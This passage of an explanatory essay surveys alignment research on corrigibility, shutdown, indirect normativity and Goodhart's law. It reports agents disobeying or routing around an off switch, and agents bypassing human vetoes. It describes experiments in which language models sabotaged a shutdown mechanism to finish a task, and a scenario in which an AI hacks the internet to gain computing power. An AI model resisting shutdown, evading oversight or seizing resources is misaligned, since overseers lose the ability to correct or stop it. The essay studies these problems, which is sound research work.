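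Arbital argues that trying to prevent this by making the agent believe it cannot learn the preference by watching people would undermine deference. The agent has a reason to let people decide only if it believes that their actions depend on the true preference, and in that case it can learn from those actions. If people instead do something fairly good under every preference the agent still considers possible, a capable agent can probably find something better under all of them.

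Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that the agent stops deferring only when nobody needs it to. If the agent gave the true preference some probability at the start and has interpreted the evidence correctly, it ends up knowing what she wants, and the vetoes it ignores are mistakes. On this view, the caretaker went wrong because he made a bad assumption about the letters. Arbital grants that a starting belief that reliably led to the right values would solve the problem. But nobody knows how to write one, and people want to be able to correct the agent because its starting belief may be wrong.

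It may also take a very long time for the agent to learn everything it can. An agent that is still 30 per cent unsure puts up with many human errors, and researchers could use the time to improve their models of how people choose. This is a reasonable case for a stopgap, but it requires the agent to be unsure about the right things. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. It therefore has a reason to ask people about the colour, but no reason to listen when they object to the paperclips.

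### Errors in the agent's own design

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent's reward function is correct apart from one unknown number. In its example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is always worth 1. One agent in ten has a programmer's sign error that turns the −50 into +54. The faulty agent rates the risky action higher in either case, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, and the expected result is about −1 even with the best human strategy.

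Adding an off switch changes nothing if the agent decides whether to obey it. The faulty agent learns from the command which of the two preferences the human has, but it believes that carrying on is better under either one, so it disobeys.

Carey then considers an agent with a hard-wired response to the shutdown command. The human can now recommend the safe action and switch off any agent that ignores her, which raises the expected result to 0.9. But if the faulty agent can find a route on which the command is not available, it will take that route and the loss returns. Carey examines two ways of using rewards to prevent this:

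- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty agent stop, but a working agent then shuts down as well and produces nothing.
- A reward equal to what the agent expects from carrying on should make it indifferent to the switch. In that case a trifle decides. If avoiding the switch costs slightly more, the agent leaves it alone, and if it can gain slightly by using the switch's parts for something else, it avoids it.

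Milli and colleagues' trial period would not catch every such error. If the agent cannot tell a good action from a bad one, and so records them as the same, it will conclude that it predicted the human perfectly and may then take the bad action forever.

People need an off switch for when other safeguards have failed. Carey argues that it therefore shouldn't depend on the agent's beliefs, reward function and categories all being right. He would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and that the agent has no incentive to remove.

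### When the agent knows things the human does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human and a shared payoff. In one example, an agent has code that will delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the agent knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

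| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the human can't tell from its question whether the code is legacy or modern. She should refuse when the version is 1.0, because the average of the two possible payoffs, 3 and −5, is negative, and agree when it is 2.0. The expected payoff is then 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected payoff rises to 1.75, because the pair now gets the 3 from legacy code with version 1.0, which she would have refused. This is the best the pair can do, and it means the agent bypasses her half the time.

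A side that knows everything useful the other knows can safely make every decision. An agent with no private information can therefore always defer to the human, even if neither side knows the whole situation. When each side knows something useful that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If the human can see the whole number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and the expected result rises from 1 to 4/3.

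Communication does not reliably restore deference either. An agent that can report everything it has observed can always leave the decision to her, but when the number of possible messages is limited, allowing one more message can turn an agent that always defers into one that almost never does.

Bypassing the human benefits her in these optimal policies, so the examples weaken the promise of deference but don't show that deferring would have been better for her. However, an outside observer may be unable to tell an agent with useful private knowledge from one like Carey's, which is wrong. Garber and colleagues also assume a single round and free human feedback.

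### When the agent does not value the answer

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions the decision theory behind the guarantee. The argument that the agent should defer closely resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. That theorem assumes the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

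Neth argues that real agents may meet neither condition. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that knows this should allow for the chance that it will update wrongly. Any chance of this, however small, creates some situations where the agent should refuse free information. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may also refuse it, because evidence can mislead them. For example, a caretaker who follows maximin would not consult an owner who might approve an orchard by mistake, because deferring could end at −10 and leaving the field alone guarantees 2. His refusal is harmless here because he leaves the field alone, but he gives up a good chance of planting what she wants.

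Neth also drops the assumption that the agent learns the human's actual preference. In his example, an assistant can book a hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mishears her answer with probability m, asking is worth 40.5 − 41m, so it should book without asking if m exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

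This margin is small because the assistant is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel. The argument is weaker for an agent that is less sure or whose mistakes would do more harm. But it shows that the guarantee can fail even if the human is perfectly rational and the agent's prior is correct.

### Giving the instruction priority

Some researchers have looked for agents that accept shutdown without having to believe that the human knows better. *The shutdown problem* (2024) describes the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when this leaves them worse off.

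Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar result by treating shutdown as part of an assistance game. If the agent's score is the value of the task plus a fixed amount that favours staying on, the agent has a reason to prevent the human from pressing the shutdown button. If the fixed amount favours shutting down, the agent has a reason to make her press it. They therefore make the human's preference depend on her instruction, so that she prefers the agent off if she has said "shut down" and on if she has not.

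A finite bonus for obeying is still not enough. If the caretaker earns 100 points for stopping when told to, he will carry on with any plan he thinks is worth over 100 points more than stopping. Ordinary utilities are *Archimedean*, meaning that no value is infinitely larger than another, so a large enough gain can outweigh any penalty. Benavoli and colleagues replace them with *lexicographic* utilities, so that the agent first compares its options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. They prove that such an agent can meet the requirements of the shutdown problem, but acknowledge that this kind of preference is hard to learn from data.

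*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a similar ordering. It first proves that, across a class of environments containing certain temptations, no single reward can satisfy all five criteria that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 for agents that accept correction. One temptation is an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as the best ordinary reward. A patient agent that maximises the reward it receives would take that action. The paper therefore uses separate rewards, and ranks those for deferring to the human, preserving the off switch, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects above the reward for the task.

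This ordering could leave the task with no influence. If the agent's first priority were to maximise the probability that the switch survives for ever, it would always prefer 0.9999 to 0.9998, and the task would matter only in the rare case of a tie. The paper avoids this by making the safety rewards depend on the next step, so that several actions can satisfy them equally well, though the agent must still be able to tell which actions those are.

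Lexical priority also leads to worse choices when the human is unreliable. If the owner errs half the time, deferring is worth 7.6 − 4.6 = 3 and planting at once is worth 4, but a caretaker who puts obedience first still defers. A designer may accept this loss to guard against errors in the caretaker's own estimate.

Benavoli and colleagues' argument for *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked, still relies on uncertainty, but its role is to keep the agent from underestimating the human. When her choices between options she cannot compare change, they can look like mistakes. If a caretaker therefore estimated her error rate at above 39 per cent, he would stop consulting her, although she had made no mistake.

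Some evidence suggests that current methods of ranking instructions do not guarantee obedience. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the developer's standing instructions there are meant to outrank the user's. These models had no strict lexical ordering, so the experiments do not test either proposal.

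Neither approach protects against an error in the top priority. An agent that misclassifies the shutdown command, like Carey's agent that confuses two actions, can pass its own test of obedience and still keep running. But a rule about one command is much shorter than a description of everything a person might want, so engineers have a better chance of checking it.

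## When the preference is defined by a computation too long to run

A designer who cannot write down everything a person wants might write down a procedure for working it out and tell the agent to serve whatever the procedure returns. Suppose the owner of the field leaves the caretaker a complete scan of her brain, a program that simulates it, and a note asking him to plant what she would choose after a thousand years of thought. The program always returns either "orchard" or "meadow". The caretaker has an exact definition of his goal and all the data it refers to. But the simulation runs no faster than a real brain, so it will not finish before he has to plant this spring.

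The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version, in which the utility of a world is how good the article's author would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. A person can state such a definition without knowing her own utility function, which probably has no simple description.

### What the proposals compute

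*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned the idea into a precise goal. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it, the computation takes in a model of a person's brain and a specified environment for that person to think in, simulates centuries of reflection, and returns whatever utility function the person settles on. To run it, an agent would have to simulate all those centuries, including anything the person works out with a computer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to counting the prime numbers below 2^(2^100), a task that takes one line to define but that nobody can carry out. Christiano believes the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an agent pursued it without restrictions, but he does not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

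Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed extrapolating the wishes of everyone alive. In his first example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. For humanity as a whole, the AI would use what it knows about the world and about people's minds, perhaps from full brain scans, to compute what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. The computation returns the wishes on which these extrapolated people largely agree. They would first decide what should replace the procedure, perhaps a different AI or a constitution.

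Nobody could run this exactly, because the people in it influence one another and small events have large effects. Yudkowsky calls the resulting unpredictability *spread*, whether it comes from quantum chance, missing facts or calculations that take too long. His essay describes the kind of computation he wants but doesn't fully specify it, leaving the central step as "something complicated".

The *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, is a more recent attempt at a full specification. A computer shows a person a large file of random data, and she thinks for a day, then saves a reply. The file is so distinctive that a mathematical formula can use it to locate that day in a description of the universe. The AI's goal depends on what she would have saved if the file had contained a real question. Leake and Persson use the question "return a good scoring of actions" in *formalizing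 the qaci alignment formal goal*. The computation takes the random file and two large collections of data that help identify the right universe, such as the AI's own code and a copy of Wikipedia. It returns a function that scores every action open to the AI.

One day is too short to work out what people value, so her reply may refer to another such day, which starts from her notes on the last. A thousand years of thought would take about 365,000 of these days. The formula also averages over possible starting states of the universe and over programs that might find the file and replace it, with more weight on simple ones. Each combination requires simulating physics. Leake and Persson expect the AI to guess which action would score well, within its limited capabilities, rather than do all these calculations.

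### Probabilities for the output of a program

An agent with any of these goals has to estimate the output of a computation, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for that. It assigns probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction. Once the program and its input are fixed, "the program returns orchard" is either provable or refutable. Under the theory, a caretaker who has read the program must therefore already be certain of the answer, and can't give orchards a probability of 0.7. The theory describes a reasoner with unlimited time to think. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list this problem, called logical uncertainty, among the open problems in designing highly reliable agents.

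A reasoner with limited time can still know a good deal about an output it cannot compute. The prime number theorem shows that about one in 9 × 10^29 of the numbers below 2^(2^100) is prime, but nobody knows whether the number of these primes is odd or even, and one half is a sensible probability for either. Similarly, the caretaker may be almost sure that the owner would not end up wanting the field paved over, but have little idea whether she would end up wanting an orchard.

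*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard for such probabilities by treating them as prices in a market. For each mathematical statement, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. Every day, a theorem prover publishes more proven statements, and traders buy and sell tickets at the reasoner's prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy (one that runs in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a shortcut kept predicting the outputs of long programs correctly and the prices didn't reflect it, a trader could use it to get steadily richer. A logical inductor's prices must therefore eventually reflect any such shortcut.

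This has several consequences:

- The price of every statement settles down, and the final prices obey the ordinary rules of probability.
- If an efficient program can write out an endless list of provable statements, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1, even if its proof is far too long to find by then.
- If a fixed share of the statements on such a list are true and no efficient method can tell which, the prices approach that share. For a sequence of digits that looks random in this sense, each possible digit gets about 10 per cent.

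Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the standard, although it is far too slow to use.

These guarantees all concern the long run, but the caretaker has one decision to make now. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A reasoner could therefore give orchards a probability of 0.999 for no reason, correct it only after a trillion days, and still be a logical inductor. The theorem prover will eventually establish what the owner's program returns, but possibly no sooner than if the caretaker had run the program. No program can calculate, for statements in general, how long the prices will take to settle.

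### Whether to compute for longer

However the caretaker arrives at his probabilities, he can improve them by running part of the program. *Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) treats a computation as an action. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the loss from the time spent computing. The value-of-information formula gives the expected improvement, with the result of the computation in place of a person's reply.

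Suppose the caretaker runs the simulation for ten days and then asks the simulated owner what she thinks so far. Assume this truncated run agrees with the full run 75 per cent of the time, whichever answer the full run would return. The result is as useful to him as a letter from the owner with 75 per cent accuracy. He plants an orchard if the run returns "orchard" and leaves the field alone if it returns "meadow", which improves his choice by 1.3 on average. If each day of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1, he gains 0.3 overall.

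A longer run might agree with the full one more often:

| Length of run | Agreement with the full run | Improvement in the choice | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60% | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 10 days | 75% | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 30 days | 90% | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A caretaker who considers only the next day of computing will never start, because one day's result cannot change what he plants. Under Russell and Wefald's practical rules, an agent similarly values each computation as if it would act immediately afterwards. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, instead treat the choice of what to compute as a sequence of decisions, much as Boutilier treats the questions in an interview.

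Even perfect knowledge of the output would improve the caretaker's choice by only 6. Each day of computation subtracts 0.1, so he should never adopt a plan that takes more than 60 days on average. The full run would subtract at least 36,500. But a limit on the average does not guarantee that every run ends, and Hay and colleagues give an example in which the best policy for choosing computations does not always reach a decision.

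The same arithmetic gives an agent a reason to acquire more computers. A faster machine that could finish the full run by spring would be worth up to 6 to the caretaker, and much more to an agent with the future of humanity at stake. In one scenario for QACI, the AI hacks the internet and turns large uninhabited areas into computing hardware to make better guesses about its goal. Defenders expect it to do this carefully, because even a rough guess at the output suggests that people would hate the damage. Critics reply that building an AI that does this safely would already require solving most of the problem.

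### How this differs from asking a person

The 75 per cent in the calculation above is an assumption. To estimate it, the caretaker would have to compare truncated runs with full ones, which he can do only for questions whose full runs finish. He might try 100 small questions, such as the colour of the gate, that the simulated owner decides within a month. If the ten-day result matches the final one in 75 of them, he has learned how reliable it is for questions of that kind.

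But the question about the field takes a thousand years to settle, perhaps because her early opinions don't last. If ten-day runs agree with the full run only half the time on such questions, a caretaker who trusts the figure of 75 per cent gets an expected value of 3, before subtracting the loss from delay. He would have got 4 by planting an orchard at once. The ten-day run is worse than planting at once whenever the real agreement is below about 61 per cent. Further computing may not reveal the problem either, because a simulated person could change her mind in year 20 and change it back in year 600.

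A living owner may correct a caretaker who misread her letter once she sees the field, but he may never find out that he misjudged an unfinished program. A logical inductor has the same difficulty, because it learns how reliable a shortcut is from cases that the theorem prover eventually settles. Asking a person again can help, but rerunning a deterministic program to the same point gives the same result every time.

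In other ways a program is easier to question. The caretaker can restart the simulated owner from the original scan before each question, so she need not get tired. He can also pause the simulation, reword a question, or look for a proof about the program's output without running it. And he can use evidence from outside the program, such as the real owner's letters, because whatever shaped her tastes also shaped the scan.

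When the output is too unpredictable, Yudkowsky would have an AI leave the problem unsolved and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Where people's future choices are hard to predict, it should keep their options open. He also wants it to require less evidence to forbid something than to command it. In his example, people's distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That may not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. These rules are sensible if the AI can tell how uncertain it is. An AI that has checked itself only on easy questions may be confident about a hard one and fail to stop.

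### Preferences that no program can compute

In the cases so far, the full computation would finish if someone could run it for long enough. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues that a rational agent's preferences need not meet even this condition. The argument is against *reductive utility*, the view that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that utility is a function of worlds, and that some program can compute that function to any desired precision.

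Requiring a utility function to be computable rules out even some preferences that are easy to understand. A program that calculates a world's utility to within 0.01 reads only a finite part of the world's description before it halts, so the unread part can change the utility only by about that amount. Suppose someone gets 10 for pressing a button on any day she likes, and −10 if she never presses it. A program can search her future for the day she presses it and return 10 if it finds one. If she never presses it, the program searches forever, because no finite stretch of days without a press rules out a later one. Therefore, no program can compute this utility function.

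Demski prefers a framework from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events. An event can be as coarse as "the caretaker plants an orchard", and the agent never has to evaluate a whole universe. The values only have to fit together. For two events A and B that cannot both happen,

U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

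Suppose an observer thinks there is a one-half chance that the woman will never press the button, a one-quarter chance that she will press it on the first day, a one-eighth chance that she will press it on the second, and so on. The expected utility starts at 0. It falls to about −3.3 if the first day passes without a press, and to −6 if the second does too. The observer can keep updating this expectation without knowing whether she will ever press the button. Demski would go further and replace the utility function with a logical inductor's expectations.

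Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, reviewed *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* and found the argument weak. She doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather researchers understood the computable ones first. She also shows that moving from worlds to events does not always make the numbers computable. Suppose chance picks a computer program at random, and the woman presses the button on day n if that program halts after n steps. A program can compute the probability that she presses it on any given day. But the probability that she ever presses it is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. The expected utility is 20 times that constant, minus 10, so no program can compute it either.

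Kosoy also objects that such functions may have no best policy. If pressing the button on day n gives a utility of 10 − 1/n, waiting another day is always better, but never pressing it is the worst choice. She agrees with Demski that an agent should not need to know microscopic physics to have preferences. She proposes defining utility in terms of the large-scale things people care about and letting the agent learn how physics produces them.

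This dispute hardly matters for the owner's thousand years of thought, because her program halts and its output is computable in principle. It would matter if she wanted the caretaker to follow her reflection wherever it led and the reflection never ended, because there would be no final verdict for a program to return. Demski's proposal describes how an agent could act on expectations about such a verdict, and the same approach works for a verdict that exists but takes a lot of computation to reach. But the proposal does not ensure that the expectations are good. Demski accepts that when delay has a real benefit, an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing the button for ever, while always believing it will press it later. Logical induction is not guaranteed to converge to correct beliefs on uncomputable questions of this kind.

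### Objections to delegating the definition

Even a perfect estimate of the output is only as useful as the definition is faithful to the person's preference. Yudkowsky points out that someone could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the owner's brain scan is corrupt, in which case the program is equally likely to return either planting, whatever she wants. The full run then matches her real preference only 90 per cent of the time, and knowing its output is worth 4 to her instead of 6. The ten-day run matches her preference 70 per cent of the time and improves the choice by about 0.8, which is less than the run costs.

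The caretaker will make this correction if he treats the program's output as evidence of what the owner wants, but he has no reason to if his goal is the output itself. More computing then makes him better at serving a corrupted scan, and he will listen to the living owner only as far as her words help him predict what the program returns.

The definition of QACI could pick out the wrong file, because someone else in the space of possible universes may have produced the same random data in order to supply their own answers. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by preferring the matching world closest in time to the intended one. Some critics have a more basic worry that the mathematics for describing what would have happened if the file had been different may be wrong, which better guesses about the output would not fix.

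Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and answer only yes or no. But an American from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might have vetoed it, perhaps because of interracial marriage. Yudkowsky expects that even a good future would contain something that horrifies people today. The judge would also see only the AI's prediction, which may be wrong in the cases that nobody can check.

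The simulated deliberators can make mistakes. If each day of QACI has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that ruins the reply, such as coffee spilt on the keyboard, the chance of at least one accident over 365,000 days is about 31 per cent. The designers could put slightly different questions to a thousand copies of the person each day and discard garbled replies. This would deal with accidents, because they happen to each copy independently, but not with a mistake that every copy makes or a bad idea that spreads through the notes. In the worst case, someone in the simulated world builds a hostile AI that takes over the answer file and writes in its own goal.

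The agent that will act on the answer may also influence it. If the simulated people think about how that agent will behave, they may return a goal that is easy for it to satisfy. One safeguard is to write the program so that it takes no input from the agent, but the simulated people could still decide to model the agent, perhaps for good reasons. The simulation may also harm them. If a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious, the agent creates someone each time it runs one and perhaps kills her when it stops, and it should take this into account when deciding whether to run the simulation.

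Even if nothing goes wrong inside any of the computations, they could give different results because they put people in very different conditions. Christiano's proposal has someone reflect for centuries in an environment that the designer specifies. In QACI, the person starts afresh every day and remembers only what fits in a file. Yudkowsky refuses to extrapolate people as if each had made their decisions alone, because living with others is part of how they would grow. He hopes that people's extrapolated wishes could be used to compare the possible procedures and choose the best. But he allows that different starting points may lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and he would accept any that gives people a good place to live.

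The owner might want an orchard after a thousand years alone and a meadow after a thousand years among her neighbours. With a faster computer, the caretaker could be surer of both results, but he still wouldn't know which to follow. He could average them, but he would have to choose the weights and a common scale himself, and she wrote the note so that he wouldn't have to decide such things for her.

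## Why a probability distribution over preferences may not be enough

The caretaker acts on a probability for each preference the owner might have, whether he watches her, writes to her, waits for her or estimates what a program will return. He maximises an average weighted by those probabilities, which is a proxy for what she actually prefers, so Goodhart's law can apply to it too.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

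The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people start using them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is the target plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise. The nursery's best-reviewed apple tree is probably a good tree that also had lucky reviews.
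- *Extremal*: very high scores occur in conditions where nobody has checked the proxy. More manure means a bigger crop over the range a gardener has tried, but a huge dose kills the trees.
- *Causal*: acting on the proxy breaks its link with the target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind measurements to site windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other goals exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

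Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional variant the most fundamental, because it affects every inexact measure. It is also the one that probabilities handle best.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the caretaker compares 1,000 planting plans. The true value v of each plan is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. His estimate is u = v + x, where the error x is another independent draw from the same distribution. For any plan he picks before seeing the estimates, the error averages zero.

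The estimates have variance 2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the highest estimate averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. True value and error have equal variance, so on average each accounts for half of any estimate. The caretaker is therefore wrong to expect 4.6 from the plan he chooses, which is worth only about 2.3 on average. Decision analysts call this disappointment the *optimiser's curse*. He has still chosen well, because a random plan would be worth 0 on average and he has no better way to use these estimates.

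A Bayesian caretaker corrects each estimate before he relies on it. When the true values have mean 0, the expected true value is

E[v | u] = u · var(v) / (var(v) + var(x))

Here both variances are 1, so he halves every estimate. He expects 2.3 from the winning plan and, on average, gets it. Halving the estimates doesn't change their order, so he chooses the same plan as before.

The order can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose he estimates the value of a familiar apple variety at 3, with an error variance of 1, and that of an exotic one at 5, with an error variance of 9. On average, the familiar apple is worth 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and the exotic one 5 × 1/10 = 0.5.

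The *AISC team report*, from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, proves that if an agent takes the action with the highest unbiased estimate, that estimate is on average at least as high as the action's true value, and usually higher. If the agent instead takes the action with the highest Bayesian expected value, that expected value equals the true value on average, whatever the shape of the distributions. The proof assumes that the true values and errors follow the distribution the agent uses.

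### The case for maximising over a good distribution

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that designers do not need to abandon expected-utility maximisation because of Goodhart's law. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Designers know more about human preferences than a simple proxy contains, including some facts about their own ignorance.
2. They can put this knowledge into a probability distribution over utility functions.
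3. An agent with such a distribution gets the best expected result by maximising expected utility.
4. If its plan still looks like a Goodhart failure, either the plan is fine or the designers have left out something they know. The remedy is to add what is missing.

Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) illustrates the fourth step with a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. The robot thinks there is a 50.1 per cent chance that it earns a point for each turn on the left, and a 49.9 per cent chance that it earns one for each turn on the right instead. Staying on the left for ever maximises its expected points, although it earns nothing if the less likely rule is true. This is the right choice if the robot's beliefs about the reward are complete. It looks wrong to people because they suspect that the beliefs leave something out, such as diminishing returns.

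Suppose the robot has 100 turns and the reward is the square root of the number of turns spent on the correct square. Staying on the left has an expected reward of 0.501 × 10, or about 5. Spending 50 turns on each square gives a reward of 7.1 for certain, so the robot now divides its time while still maximising expected utility.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), also by Armstrong, has a larger example. People care about 105 variables. The agent knows five of them, and knows that the other 100 are somewhere in a list of 1,000. It has a budget of 1,000, and investing x in a variable raises it from 0 to √x. If all the variables are equally cheap to raise, the result depends on the goal as follows:

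| What the agent maximises | Investment in each known variable | Investment in each of the other 1,000 | Average level of the 105 | Lowest level among the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five known variables | 200 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 67 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third goal reflects the view that human value is fragile, so that losing any one important thing ruins the outcome. Armstrong also makes some of the 1,000 variables much harder to raise. An agent that maximises the expected mean almost ignores these variables. An agent that maximises the expected minimum neglects them when there are only a few, because there is a chance that none of them matters. Once there are about 40, at least one almost certainly matters, so the agent protects them all.

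Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, concludes that no Goodhart problem remains if designers account properly for all their uncertainty. But he allows that they may currently be unable to imagine some of it. In the 105-variable example, he also supplied the list of possible variables and assumed that having more of any of them was never bad.

### Demski's objections

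In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski argues against relying on a probability distribution over preferences. He begins with the intuition that if optimising a slightly wrong utility function is dangerous, so is optimising an average of several, because the average is also slightly wrong. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but this is only a difference of degree.

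He objects mainly to the second step of Armstrong's argument. The Bayesian caretaker avoids disappointment only if his starting beliefs are objectively correct. Suppose the caretaker halves his estimates as before, but the error variance is really 3. The highest estimate now averages 6.5, so he expects about 3.2 but gets 1.6.

After enough disappointments, he could learn to lower his estimates further. Demski calls a learner *calibrated* if the things it values at 3 turn out to be worth 3 on average, and likewise for every other number. Calibration removes much of the regressional problem, but Bayesian updating does not guarantee calibration. Even a calibrated learner needs past cases to learn from, and there are few or none for the extreme plans that a hard optimiser prefers.

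Many guarantees for Bayesian learning also assume *realizability*, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Without it, the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose the owner wants half an orchard and half a meadow, but the caretaker considers only that she wants all orchard or all meadow. Each time she shops, she is equally likely to buy saplings or seed. With β = 1, each purchase multiplies the odds of the matching taste by e, or about 2.7. After 100 purchases, one kind outnumbers the other by about eight on average, and a lead of eight makes him more than 99.9 per cent sure of a taste she does not have. If she keeps buying, the lead will change sides repeatedly, and he will become just as sure of the opposite.

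Even if the true preference is among the candidates, the others can outweigh it. Suppose scores under each candidate preference range from −10 to 10, and the true preference has probability w. A plan that scores −10 under the true preference and 10 under all the others has an expected score of 10 − 20w. A compromise that scores 5 under every candidate has an expected score of 5, so the agent rejects the compromise if w is below 0.25. With w at 0.2, a hard optimiser knowingly takes a one-in-five risk of the worst possible outcome. If no compromise is available, only a probability above one half guarantees the true preference any influence. As Demski puts it, the weight on a hypothesis sets the rate at which the agent trades it against others, rather than reserving a share of the resources for it.

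He accepts that the real situation should be better than this worst case, because candidates that fit the same evidence should agree on a good deal. But they agree most about familiar plans. Unfamiliar plans are more numerous and the candidates' scores for them vary more, so a thorough search may find a plan that scores extremely high under most candidates and terribly under one.

One commenter on Demski's essay replies that the agent should ask people before it carries out such a plan. If w is 0.2 and there is only one rival candidate, a perfect answer raises the expected value from 6 to 10, so asking is worth up to 4. Demski answers that there is a limit to what the agent will sacrifice for information. It would not take people apart atom by atom to learn the finer details of what they want. At some point it will stop asking, and it may be left with candidates that it can't tell apart without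 sacrificing too much. It will then optimise their average as hard as it can.

### Diminishing returns and weighted products

Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary, and would ensure it by defining the preference as the output of a specified process, so that the hypotheses include the true preference by definition. This works only if the process captures what people want. As with the owner's brain scan, the risk is now that the definition is wrong, rather than that the list of hypotheses is incomplete.

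He also argues that a preference can lose everything in the vote only if its value is roughly proportional to resources. Suppose two candidate preferences, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, compete for one field, and the value of each is the square root of its share of the land. The best division gives the less likely preference about 6 per cent of the land, which provides 24 per cent of its maximum value, because the first small share is worth so much under a square root. If value were proportional to land, the less likely preference would get no land.

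This reply depends on information about where the steep losses are. Armstrong says designers have to include that information to have any chance of defeating Goodhart's law. Demski agrees that including it helps but doubts that it solves the whole problem.

Demski mentions a different way to combine the candidates. Instead of adding up their utilities, the agent could multiply them, using each probability as an exponent:

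score(a) = Π u(a)^P(u)

The product is zero if the plan scores zero under any candidate with positive probability, however well it scores under the others. Ranking plans by this product is the same as ranking them by the expected logarithm of utility, so the agent is still maximising an average, but one with diminishing returns built in.

Multiplying also partly solves the problem of finding a common scale. Tripling all of one candidate's utilities multiplies every plan's score by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. But the zero point now matters, because utilities cannot be negative and the designer has to decide what counts as zero for each candidate.

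The protection is also weaker than it looks. If a candidate has probability 0.2, a plan worth 0.1 under that candidate and 10 under all the others scores about 4. This beats a plan worth 3 under every candidate, even though it achieves almost nothing under the unlikely one. Demski expects the proposal to have problems, and offers it only to show that decision theory does not require an agent to sacrifice one candidate for the rest.

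### When a high estimate is bad news

A higher estimate does not always mean a higher expected value, although it did in the first example. Suppose the true values are again standard normal, but nine in ten of the caretaker's estimates have an error variance of 1, the rest have an error variance of 100, and he cannot tell which are which.

| Estimate | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
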